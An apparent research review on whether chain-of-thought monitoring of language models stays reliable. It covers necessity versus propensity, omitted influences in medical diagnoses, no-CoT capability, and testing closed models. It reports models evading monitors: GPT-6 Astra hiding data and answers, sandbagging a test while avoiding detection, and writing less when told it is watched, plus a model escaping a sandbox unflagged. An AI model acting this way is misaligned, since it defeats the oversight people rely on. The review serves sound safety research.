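The argument above depends on necessity, but many of the cases monitors have caught so far may instead be due to propensity, a model's tendency to write down what it is doing even when it doesn't have to. That tendency can change if a model learns that someone is monitoring its CoT, or if training that penalises long CoTs teaches it to leave out important steps. A monitor that relies on propensity can still catch misconduct, but an innocent-looking CoT is then weak evidence that the model is behaving well. Necessity should be more dependable, because a model that stopped writing the steps would fail at the task. Even so, Korbak and colleagues expect fewer tasks to require written reasoning as models learn to do more silently, and OpenAI has already reported reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra.

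An accuracy gap between thinking on and off is evidence only about whether the model needs its written reasoning. A monitor may work well even on a task with no gap, as long as the model still habitually writes down what it is doing.

Later papers, including the one by Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, report that a 2025 study by Emmons, Jenner and colleagues found that models struggled to evade monitors on tasks hard enough to require a CoT. Bürger and colleagues count the 2025 study as one of only two earlier studies that demonstrably tested such tasks, and both found monitoring to be almost perfect. The experiments by Bürger and colleagues, from October 2026, are the strongest evidence that this result doesn't hold in general.

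### What the reasoning is needed for

Bürger and colleagues argue that asking whether a model needs its CoT is too simple, because the model may need it for the task but not for the thing the monitor is looking for, which they call the monitored property. They propose a four-level scale in which each level adds a requirement to the one before. The table illustrates the scale with their example of a model that cheats on a programming task, where the monitored property is whether the model cheats.

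| Level | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. The model may not need its CoT. | The task is easy, and so is the cheat, such as writing the expected test results straight into the program. |
| 1 | The model needs its CoT to arrive at the answer. | The model has to reason at length to find out that it can't solve the task honestly, but the cheat is still easy. |
| 2 | The model can't process the monitored property separately from the CoT. | The possibility of cheating affects the reasoning at several points, but no part of the reasoning is mainly about cheating. |
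| 3.m | The model needs at least m passes in a row that are mainly about the monitored property. | The cheat is so complicated that the model has to plan it over m tokens. |

At Level 0 the model may not use its CoT, and a monitor may find only a rationalisation there. At Level 1 the CoT can't be a rationalisation of an answer the model already had, but the model could still decide to cheat in a single pass at the end, leaving no trace in the text. Even at Level 3.m the model might write unrelated words while it plans. Bürger and colleagues expect, but have not tested, that monitoring will become reliable when m is large enough, provided that training hasn't taught the model to hide its reasoning, the model has little control over its CoT, and the text stays readable.

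Turning thinking off removes the whole chain of thought at once. The resulting drop in accuracy can place a task at Level 1, but it can't show that the monitored property belongs at a higher level.

### Scoring what the text leaves out

To test monitoring at Level 1, Bürger and colleagues needed cases in which something influenced the answer, the model needed its CoT, and they could check whether the CoT mentioned the influence. They used questions that contain many separate pieces of information, such as a patient's age, sex and test results. They removed one piece at a time and measured how often the model still gave a particular answer, usually the correct one. The score uses three probabilities of that answer:

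- p11, when the prompt contains the piece of information and the model writes a CoT
- p01, when the prompt leaves it out and the model writes a CoT
- p10, when the prompt contains it and the model answers directly

The difference between p11 and p01 is the total effect of the information. Dividing it by p11 gives R:

R = (p11 − p01) / p11

R is the smallest share of these answers that the information must have influenced. Epidemiologists use the same quantity, called the excess fraction, to estimate how many cases of a disease are due to some exposure. The articulation rate is the share of the answers whose CoT uses the information in its reasoning. The score compares the two:

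M1 = min(1, articulation rate / R)

Bürger and colleagues calculate M1 only when the total effect is above 0.08 and p10 is below 0.01, which means the model almost never gives the answer directly. A score of 1 means that the CoTs mention the influence at least as often as it must have occurred, and any lower score is a failure of monitoring.

Suppose a model reaches the right diagnosis in 500 of 1,000 runs when the prompt states the patient's sex and in 400 of 1,000 when it doesn't. When forced to answer directly, it gives that diagnosis with a probability of 0.4%. Then p11 = 0.50 and p01 = 0.40, so the total effect is 0.10 and both conditions hold. R is 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.20, so the patient's sex must have influenced at least 100 of the 500 correct answers. If only 10 of those 500 CoTs use it in their reasoning, the articulation rate is 0.02 and M1 is 0.02 / 0.20 = 0.10, which means the CoTs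 mention the influence at most a tenth as often as they should.

The true figure could be even lower, because R is a cautious estimate. Bürger and colleagues give the example of a laboratory value that a model relies on whenever it is present. If the model can still use other evidence to reach the right diagnosis half the time without that value, R is only 0.5, even though the value influenced every answer.

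### Influences that the model didn't mention

The clearest failures came from a data set of thyroid patients. Qwen3-8B had to choose among ten diagnoses using 22 attributes, including the patient's sex, medical history and hormone levels. Another language model then read each CoT and judged whether it used an attribute in its reasoning or only repeated it. This distinction matters because Qwen3-8B often began by restating the patient's details. The researchers checked 498 of these judgments across three data sets and agreed with 93% to 95% of them.

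The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers. Another attribute, which recorded whether there was a query about the patient's use of the thyroid hormone thyroxine, influenced at least 24%. The CoTs almost never gave either attribute as a reason, so M1 was close to zero for both, even though the model needed its CoT to reach these answers.

Those percentages are averages over only the patients for whom the attribute had a total effect above 0.08 and a direct answer almost never gave the right diagnosis. For a mild form of underactive thyroid, the diagnosis that the researchers studied most closely, 13 of the 50 to 100 sampled patients met both conditions for sex, and 14 did for the thyroxine query. So the model didn't always leave the influence of a patient's sex out of its CoT, but when that influence was substantial, a monitor reading the CoT would have had almost no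 sign of it.

A second medical data set, with 48 possible diagnoses, gave similar results for age and sex. In a third task, the model had to guess an Olympic athlete's sport. Its CoTs seemed to understate the influence of the host city, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Bürger and colleagues also tested questions where the prompt hints at an answer and the model follows the hint without mentioning it. Earlier studies had most often found monitoring to fail on this kind of question. For Qwen3-8B, they could not calculate M1 on these questions because the model could pick the suggested option without a CoT. Such failures therefore don't count against the claim that needed reasoning is monitorable. In two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-4-E4B, some of the hinted answers did require a CoT, and M1 was still below 1.

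### Whether the influence passes through the reasoning

The thyroid results may be compatible with much of the necessity argument. The model might need its CoT to interpret the hormone levels, and then adjust the answer for the patient's sex in one final forward pass. That adjustment would not require written reasoning, so there would be no reason to expect the CoT to show the influence of the patient's sex.

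Bürger and colleagues tested this with early answering. They took CoTs that the model had written without knowing the patient's sex and forced an answer at 20 points in each one to find the earliest point after which the most likely answer no longer changed. They then added the patient's sex to the prompt and asked for the answer again at that point, keeping the CoT's words and the model's stored results for them unchanged. The model therefore had a single pass in which to use the new information.

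The resulting change in the probability of the right diagnosis is the direct effect. If the model could adjust for sex at the end, the direct effect should be about as large as the total effect. It was about 7% of the total effect for sex and about 14% for the thyroxine query. Most of the influence therefore depended on computation the model did while writing, which places these failures at Level 2 or above.

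The team also repeated the test with only the words fixed, so that the model could recompute its internal results for those words with the new information in view. The direct effect of sex hardly changed, at about 8% of the total effect, while that of the thyroxine query rose to about 22%. Most of each attribute's effect apparently came from changing what the model went on to write, even though the text didn't name either attribute.

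The researchers don't know how this happened, but they suggest three possibilities. The attribute may slightly bias many steps that aren't about it. The model may use the attribute implicitly, for example by judging a hormone level against the normal range for men without saying so. Or the model may reason about the attribute internally without writing that reasoning down.

These possibilities would matter differently to an observer. A doctor who used the normal range for men might not mention it either, and few people would call that concealment. But the same omission would prevent a monitor from finding out whether the patient's sex affected the diagnosis. It also weakens the hope that any influence acting through the text must appear in it.

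### How far the counterevidence reaches

All these tasks are benign, and a patient's sex is a fact in the prompt rather than a plan the model has to work out. Korbak and colleagues are most confident about long plans such as sabotage, which would belong at Level 3.m, a level the experiments don't reach. The experiments also concern only why a model gave an answer. A monitor may be better at detecting what a model is doing, and Bürger and colleagues cite earlier work in which monitors caught cheating on programming tasks with high reliability.

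The largest model tested has 31 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The experiments took about 5,000 hours on high-end graphics processors, mainly because each attribute requires its own set of chains of thought, and larger models would have needed much more computing time. The results therefore don't show how often the most capable models leave out such influences.

No CoT can mention everything that affected an answer, so it is fair to expect only the main factors. For their score, Bürger and colleagues assume that an attribute with a consistent and sizeable effect is one of those factors, but it might instead tip a series of close decisions without ever being a major consideration. The 0.08 threshold makes this less likely but can't rule it out. The score also doesn't penalize false alarms, so a model that named every attribute as a reason would score perfectly, even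 though an observer couldn't tell which attributes had affected its answers.

The direct-answer probability below 1% in the necessity test could also partly reflect an unfamiliar format, since the prompts the team printed contain no solved examples. The format is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same answer prefix produced the right diagnosis much more often when it followed a longer part of the CoT.

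### Longer and shorter reasoning

If models reveal more when they need to reason more, longer CoTs should be easier to monitor. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) examined this with a large set of tests that later studies have often reused. The tests cover whether something in the prompt influenced the model, which steps the model took, and whether its output has a property such as cheating. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Stickland, 2026) reports that the OpenAI team found longer CoTs tend to be easier to monitor.

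The OpenAI tests use a score from 0 to 1. In its basic form, the score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0. Duzan and Stickland put the average score across the OpenAI tests at roughly 0.7 to 0.8.

However, the number of words is probably not what matters. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three reasoning models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to write shorter CoTs. They then added misleading remarks to medical questions, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a particular wrong answer, and checked whether a monitor could detect when the remark had changed the model's answer.

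Most of the trained models lost 0.1 or less on the monitoring score. Only the tightest length limit caused larger losses, which exceeded 0.2 in all three models. In Qwen3-4B, the score fell from 0.87 to 0.62. The loss depended on how much training had shortened the CoT, not on its final length. For instance, one version of Olmo3-7B wrote longer CoTs than a version of Qwen3-8B but scored 0.49, while the Qwen3-8B version scored 0.83.

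The heavily shortened CoTs failed in two ways. With Qwen3-8B, the share of misled answers in which the CoT appeared to ignore the remark rose from 6% to 40%. Qwen3-4B more often kept the remark but presented it as confirmation of a medical argument, so the monitor had no reason to think the remark had decided the answer.

On a different test, in which models adjusted their advice to a user's known opinions, no trained model lost more than 0.08, even when its CoTs were 70% shorter. Lewis-Lim and colleagues point out that a model may need only one sentence to disclose such an influence. Neither task seems to force the model to write that sentence, so both tests probably measure propensity more than necessity. If so, a strong propensity can persist under considerable pressure to be brief.

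Training can also make CoTs longer and less informative. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with different limits on response length. After training, its average monitoring score was 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens and 0.29 with a limit of 8,192, although the model solved slightly more problems with the higher limit. This is compatible with the OpenAI finding, which concerns how long a model reasons when it answers rather than how long it was allowed to reason in training.

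Their results on difficulty are harder to reconcile with a simple version of the necessity argument. If needing to reason were enough to make a model transparent, monitoring scores should rise on harder problems, where the model needs its reasoning more. They placed hints in the prompts and checked whether a monitor could detect the hints' influence. The scores fell as logic puzzles became larger, and they were lower on graduate-level science questions than on easier ones.

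Xiong and colleagues suggest that a model that can't solve a hard problem falls back on the hint without saying so. The model would need written reasoning to solve the problem but not to copy the hint, so the problem's difficulty is a poor guide to whether the hint will appear in the text. They tested only small models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, and a stronger model might rely less on hints for the same problems.

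The same study gives mixed evidence on whether a model that depends more on its reasoning is easier to monitor. The researchers changed the conclusion in the model's finished reasoning and checked whether its answer changed too. In Qwen3-4B, versions whose answers followed the altered conclusion more often also tended to have higher monitoring scores. The relationship was less consistent in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. In both models, versions with higher monitoring scores tended to have answers with less attention to the reasoning and more to the question. Attention is only a rough guide to what causes an answer, but this pattern would be unexpected if monitorability came mainly from dependence on the reasoning.

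### Testing the property instead of the task

A large accuracy gap shows that the model needs its written reasoning for the task, but the property being monitored may not depend on that reasoning. Duzan and Stickland gave seven reasoning models questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test on which a CoT improves accuracy substantially. Each question followed solved examples whose correct answers were all in the same position, and the models tended to choose that position. A monitor that knew which position to look for scored only 0.18. The models needed their CoTs for the science and mathematics, but they could pick up the pattern without writing about it.

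The obvious remedy is to run the comparison on the monitored property itself. Duzan and Stickland did something close to this with everyday choices, such as which of two flights to book. In the ordinary version, the user mentions in passing that one airline's parent company has broken employment law. This remark often changed the model's choice, but the monitor rarely found signs of its influence in the CoT.

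In another version, the model had to follow a chain of facts to work out which airline the complaint concerned. For example, one airline operates under another company's licence, that company hires a third to handle baggage, and the third has withheld overtime pay. The real chains were longer, with their links scattered through the prompt. The researchers asked each model which option the complaint concerned, with and without reasoning, and lengthened the chain until the model could answer only with reasoning. Six links were enough to make reasoning necessary for most models, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 needed fifteen.

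This time there was a gap on the influence itself. The monitor detected the influence in 51% of the cases in which the model's choice had changed, compared with 12% when the same fact appeared as a simple remark. This supports the idea behind the necessity argument, since the monitor did much better when the model had to reason about the fact. But it still missed about half the cases, even though the researchers had told it exactly what to look for.

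The misses have several possible causes. A model has to trace the chain in writing to find out which airline is involved, but it doesn't have to write that this affected its choice. The monitor also saw only a summary of the Claude models' reasoning, because Anthropic doesn't release the full text. Some choices may also have changed by chance, although the researchers had first selected cases where the model's usual choice was stable.

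Necessity is part of the first of Davies and Bearman's five conditions for useful monitoring. The text must also be readable and reflect the model's computation, the monitor must catch harmful behaviour when it reads the text, and the text must give the monitor more information than the model's actions do. A model could meet the first condition and still fail the others. For example, it could need the extra computation that comes with a CoT but write text that doesn't reflect that computation. To measure the value of the text directly, Davies and Bearman recommend running the monitor on the same cases three times, once with only the model's actions, once with only its CoT, and once with everything.

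## Repeating the test on new and closed models

An accuracy gap measured on one version of a model may not hold for the next. In 2025, thinking raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond to 75.8%. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 89% on the same questions in September 2026 while answering directly. Thinking could raise that score by at most 11 points.

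A model's no-CoT capability is how hard a task it can do when it must answer directly. As this capability rises, tasks that used to require written steps stop requiring them, so researchers have to recheck any list of such tasks for each new model. Duzan and Stickland had to adjust for this within a single study by giving the Claude models longer chains of facts than the other models.

### Measuring no-CoT capability in minutes

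The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measures no-CoT capability in terms of how long people take to solve the same problems. It gave models mathematics competition problems and made them answer in a single pass through their layers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, reports that Astra had a time horizon of 30.9 minutes, meaning that it could solve about half of the problems that take a person that long. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a time horizon of 3.6 minutes.

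To find a time horizon, researchers estimate how long a person needs for each problem, t, and fit a curve to the model's results. A common choice is

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^−(a ln t + b))

where a is negative because longer problems are harder. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which the success rate is one half.

AISI cautioned that its estimate might be too high if some of the problems had been in Astra's training data, since the model could then recall the answers. AISI also had little time for testing. In December, its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several properties monitoring depends on are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on that work, says Astra's horizon is about 40 minutes for a strong competition student, compared with 6 minutes or less for every model tested before it. The two estimates for Astra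 differ by almost a third, but both are several times higher than any earlier model's.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a study from outside OpenAI, reached a similar figure using 37 benchmarks from many fields. The researchers set Astra to low effort and told it to give its final answer first, without planning or checking. The table shows some of the results.

| Task | Accuracy when answering directly |
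|---|---|
| Following up to ten linked lookups | 100% |
| School mathematics (GSM1k) | 97% |
| Grid patterns (ARC-AGI-1) | 92% |
| Graduate science (GPQA-Diamond) | 89% |
| Competition mathematics | 77% |
| Harder grid patterns (ARC-AGI-2) | 55% |
| Sudoku | 31% |
| KenKen, a number puzzle with arithmetic clues | 15% |

Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks. This made the time horizon hard to estimate, because a curve can't show where success falls off when the model fails too few problems. The researchers therefore tried several ways of handling the 31 benchmarks that have short answers.

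| Benchmarks included | Estimated 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| All 31 | 2.5 hours |
| Only those that Astra had not saturated | 9.2 minutes |
| All 31, plus ten imaginary ones lasting 2 to 96 hours that Astra always fails | 18.7 minutes |

The researchers settled on a range of 8 minutes to an hour, and thought 15 to 40 minutes most likely. A reader objected that the curve fitted to the real data does not predict the imaginary failures. The researchers replied that a curve fitted to saturated tasks isn't informative either, and that Astra already does badly on several puzzles that take people much less time. Both points seem right, and only real benchmarks with longer problems could resolve the disagreement.

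A half-hour horizon is also less dependable than it sounds. With the imaginary benchmarks included, the fitted value of a is −0.554. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% then divides the horizon by e^(ln 4 / 0.554), or about 12, so Astra's 80% horizon is 1.5 minutes. The 50% horizon also varies between tasks, from about 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for spotting sabotage in a record of another agent's actions. A researcher who wants to know whether Astra needs written reasoning for a particular task should test that task instead of relying on the average.

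### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI got similar results to AISI in its tests. When its researchers prevented Astra from reasoning, the model could still do a "greatly expanded" set of tasks compared with earlier models. These included tasks that require an immediate number, so the model can't move its working into the reply or a tool call. OpenAI doesn't plan to offer customers the setting it used for these tests.

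The system card also reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". OpenAI repeated its earlier monitoring tests with three monitors, which saw only the CoT, only the model's actions and outputs, or everything. Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol with the CoT-only monitor for most CoT lengths, and generally lower with the monitor that saw everything. It scored higher with the action-only monitor, but not always for reassuring reasons. In one test, both models smuggled out confidential figures, and the monitor caught Astra more often because Astra hid them more clumsily.

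Most of the loss came from shorter CoTs that omitted or played down the evidence a monitor needs, and Astra left its CoT empty or nearly empty more often. When OpenAI compared the two models at similar, longer lengths, most of the difference disappeared, but it remained in two sets of tests. In one, on health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers while the CoT gave what looked like an independent reason.

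OpenAI also gave Astra a software task and a secret mathematics problem to solve at the same time, with instructions to hide the numerical answer in its code. Astra normally needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens for these problems. It could solve some of them, but the monitor that saw everything always detected this. This supports the necessity argument for work that still requires a CoT. OpenAI concludes that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to misconduct that requires no CoT, a category that grows as models become able to do more without one.

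OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. According to its system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, the model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading CoT monitoring in some tests. The September results were therefore out of date for OpenAI's newest model within three months.

Other developers have reported changes in the same direction, but their statements don't include direct-answer scores that could be compared with AISI's 30.9 minutes. Davies and Bearman write that Anthropic has raised similar concerns, particularly about its Mythos models. Google DeepMind has called the monitorability of Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging compared to past models", while describing its CoT as legible and informative.

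*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report from AISI (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that some of the properties it tracks are weakening faster than the institute had expected. One of its experiments suggests how well a monitor performs when it sees only a model's actions. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused, and AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

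### Why newer models may need less writing

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning, at the scale then in use, did not appear to meaningfully reduce monitorability. Nine months later, however, the Astra system card reported that Astra's ability to control what it writes in its CoT had increased during reinforcement learning, more than it had in earlier models. Among CoTs of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed instructions about the text, such as avoiding certain words, 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that this control correlated with no-CoT capability. The company was fairly confident that it had not put significant direct pressure on the CoT by grading it, and was still looking for the cause.

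An OpenAI study published in November 2026 examined the whole series of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. According to the Russian business magazine Инк, newer models can increasingly solve hard problems without writing out the intermediate steps in detail. The study links this loss of transparency to growing capability, and also to architecture, training methods and the wish to save computing power.

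A developer can often choose between a small model that writes a lot and a large one that writes little. OpenAI found in 2025 that a smaller model at higher reasoning effort can match a larger one at low effort while being easier to monitor, but it uses more computation per answer. That computation costs money, so a company serving millions of requests has good reason to prefer the shorter text.

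To see how capability comes in, it helps to look at a model before it learns to reason at length. A base model has only learned to predict the next token in a large body of text. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text it has not seen:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and lower perplexity is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4. Each prediction is in effect a direct answer, because the model writes nothing before making it. Lower perplexity should therefore go with higher no-CoT capability, although we can't tell from it which tasks will become possible.

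OpenAI has published the logarithm of this figure for its own models, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* (2026). It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began solving long-standing mathematics problems. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz points out that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but has improved a great deal since GPT-5.3. This suggests a possible explanation for how the accuracy gap has changed. While base models barely improved, most of the progress came from teaching them to use written steps, which would widen the gap. Better base models can do more in each pass, which would narrow the gap on tasks they can now do without written steps.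 But perplexity doesn't measure what a model learns in later training, and scores can't be compared between companies that split text into tokens differently. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test text.

OpenAI treats these properties as imperfect proxies for the risk. It reports that, in some of the study's tests, models with more control over their chains of thought were no better at evading monitors. A model's ability to change what it writes also doesn't prove that it intends to deceive anyone. Similarly, a shrinking accuracy gap shows that a model could have done a task without writing out its reasoning, but not that it will.

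### Recurrent depth

An ordinary transformer sends each token through its stack of layers once. A looped, or recurrent-depth, transformer runs some of its layers several times before it writes a token. If a 60-layer model runs 20 of its layers four times, each token passes through 40 + 4 × 20 = 120 layers in sequence, although the model has no more weights than if it ran every layer once.

Unlike filler tokens, looping adds serial depth. A looped model might silently follow a chain of swaps or lookups that an ordinary model of the same size would have to write down. If the number of loops is fixed, the depth is still fixed, so the looped model should also fail once the chain is long enough, though at a greater length than the ordinary model. A model that could run more loops on longer problems might not have the same limit.

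Several commentators have reported that GPT-6 Astra works this way. A few days after the release, Raschka (2026) treated it as a rumour in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* (2026) later stated as fact that OpenAI had changed its architecture to let models think longer before each token of their CoT. Davies and Bearman, whose review covers the period up to October, write that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the looped design.

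Even if the reports are right, looping may not be the main reason for Astra's results. OpenAI said in the system card that it was "quite confident" that architecture did not explain the change in how well models control their CoTs. The November study lists architecture as a factor, but it concerns transparency more broadly, so both statements can be true.

A looped model's direct-answer score still shows what the model can do without writing. However, the model may do much more computation before it answers, so a direct answer does not show that it did little reasoning.

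### What an outsider can test

With a closed model, an outside researcher depends on what the provider's interface allows.

| Test | Open model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking on and off | Yes, if the model has both modes | If the provider offers the switch |
| Several effort levels | If the developer trained them | Often |
| An instruction to answer first | Yes | Often, but the model may not comply |
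| An answer prefix | Yes | Sometimes |
| Filler text in the prompt | Yes | Yes |
| Reading the full CoT | Yes | Usually a summary at most |
| Cutting or editing the CoT | Yes | Usually not |
| Probing hidden states | Yes | Usually not |

The outside test of Astra shows that a model can sometimes be tested without reasoning even if it has no off switch. The researchers checked each response and found no reasoning tokens, including in 71,000 further runs with and without filler. The same approach may fail on another model, as it did on Claude Fable 5.2 at medium effort or above. If a model complies only some of the time, throwing out the other responses can bias the score, as it probably did in the filler test of Claude Opus 4.6.

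The researchers measured only Astra's direct answers. To calculate a direct-answer gap, they would also have needed to run it on the same questions with thinking on. Checking that the model did think in those runs would also be important. When OpenAI merely told Astra that a monitor was reading its CoT, Astra wrote much less, and in some runs at the highest effort it wrote none.

A direct-answer score on a closed model is best treated as a lower bound. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt raised Astra's score in competition mathematics by about 12 points, so its first score of 77% understated what it could do without writing. A model could also hold back on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor checking the CoT for signs of deliberate underperformance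 flagged fewer than 11% of the affected questions. Nothing suggests that Astra held back in the mathematics tests, but an outsider who saw only the final scores would be unlikely to notice if it had.

Access to the written reasoning is uneven even for official evaluators. AISI found that the reasoning summaries available to ordinary users were missing for up to 80% of some long cybersecurity runs. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, could read Astra's CoT for two days. It couldn't read GPT-5.6 Sol's, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5. OpenAI faced the same problem in 2025, when it looked for outside models that expose their full CoT. It used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a small DeepSeek model and Kimi K2 Thinking.

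Closed models can change after release. OpenAI notes that its scores for earlier models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from those it published at launch. A researcher should record the date and exact version of each run, and should repeat the thinking-on and thinking-off runs together. Repeating only one could make the effect of a model update look like an effect of thinking.

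### Comparing an open model with a closed one

A fair comparison uses only methods that work on both models, and then uses the open model to check those methods:

1. Give both models the same questions, solved examples and answer format, with tools turned off so that neither can write its working in a program.
2. Run each with thinking on, with enough tokens to finish, and with the same instruction to answer first.
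3. Check every direct response for reasoning tokens and for steps written in the reply.
4. Run the open model again with an answer prefix. If its score differs from the one with the instruction, the instruction may be distorting the closed model's score too.
5. Include some new questions, in case either model has seen the old ones, and some hard enough that neither model gets nearly all of them right directly.

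Suppose both models answer the same 200 questions, and each gets 160 right with thinking and 60 right without it. Both gaps are 50 percentage points. If neither model loses any answers by thinking, each has 100 questions that it gets right only with thinking. These could be the same 100 questions for both models, or the two sets could have none in common. Finding out how much they overlap requires comparing the results question by question, because the averages are the same either way.

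Even if the models needed thinking on the same questions, they might need it for different reasons. One might have too few layers to finish the calculation in a single pass, while the other has enough but never learned to use them that way. The closed model might also loop through its layers. Even among open models, Jia and Mu found that corrupted steps misled Llama far more often than Gemma, a difference that comparing accuracy with thinking on and off could not have shown.

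Probing an open model and editing its CoTs can suggest what to test on a closed model, but can't establish how the closed model works, even when both models show the same gap in accuracy between thinking on and off. For example, if the open model's direct answers fail beyond a certain number of swaps, a researcher can vary the number of swaps for the closed model too. Similar accuracy curves would be better evidence of a similar limit than one matching gap, though the cause could still differ.

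### What developers disclose

Outsiders could learn more if developers published the same information about each model. Davies and Bearman set out five conditions for useful monitoring and propose that developers report one indicator for each. The first indicator is whether qualified outsiders can read the full CoT and check the relevant details of the architecture. The other four are measurements, such as a legibility score and the share of harmful behaviour that gets past the monitor.

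They chose the five from 21 candidates, scoring each for how informative and practical it would be. They then checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed up to mid-October 2026. No company had reported all five, but each had been reported by at least one, so none seems impossible to publish.

None of the five is a direct-answer score. Architectural details would show whether a model can loop through its layers, and so how much serial computation it could do before each token, but not how much of that computation it had learned to use. AISI's comparison of Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol did show a change of this kind, using only the models' answers. Publishing both direct-answer and thinking-on accuracy on a shared set of problems would be a useful addition.

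Davies and Bearman deliberately let developers choose their tests, so that companies can adopt better ones and can't as easily train for a particular test. But two companies could then report the same property in ways that no one can compare. Davies and Bearman acknowledge that the lack of standard methods already makes it difficult to compare developers, and that outsiders can't easily repeat results that rest on private tests.

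Companies have reason to withhold some of this information, because competitors could use a full CoT to train their own models and it sometimes contains dangerous information. Publicity also has limited effect, since OpenAI disclosed Astra's lower monitorability and released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend repeating their audit with deeper access, through either evaluators who work inside the companies or an independent verification organisation. With enough access, such evaluators could also edit a closed model's CoT or probe its hidden states, tests that outsiders can now run only on open models.
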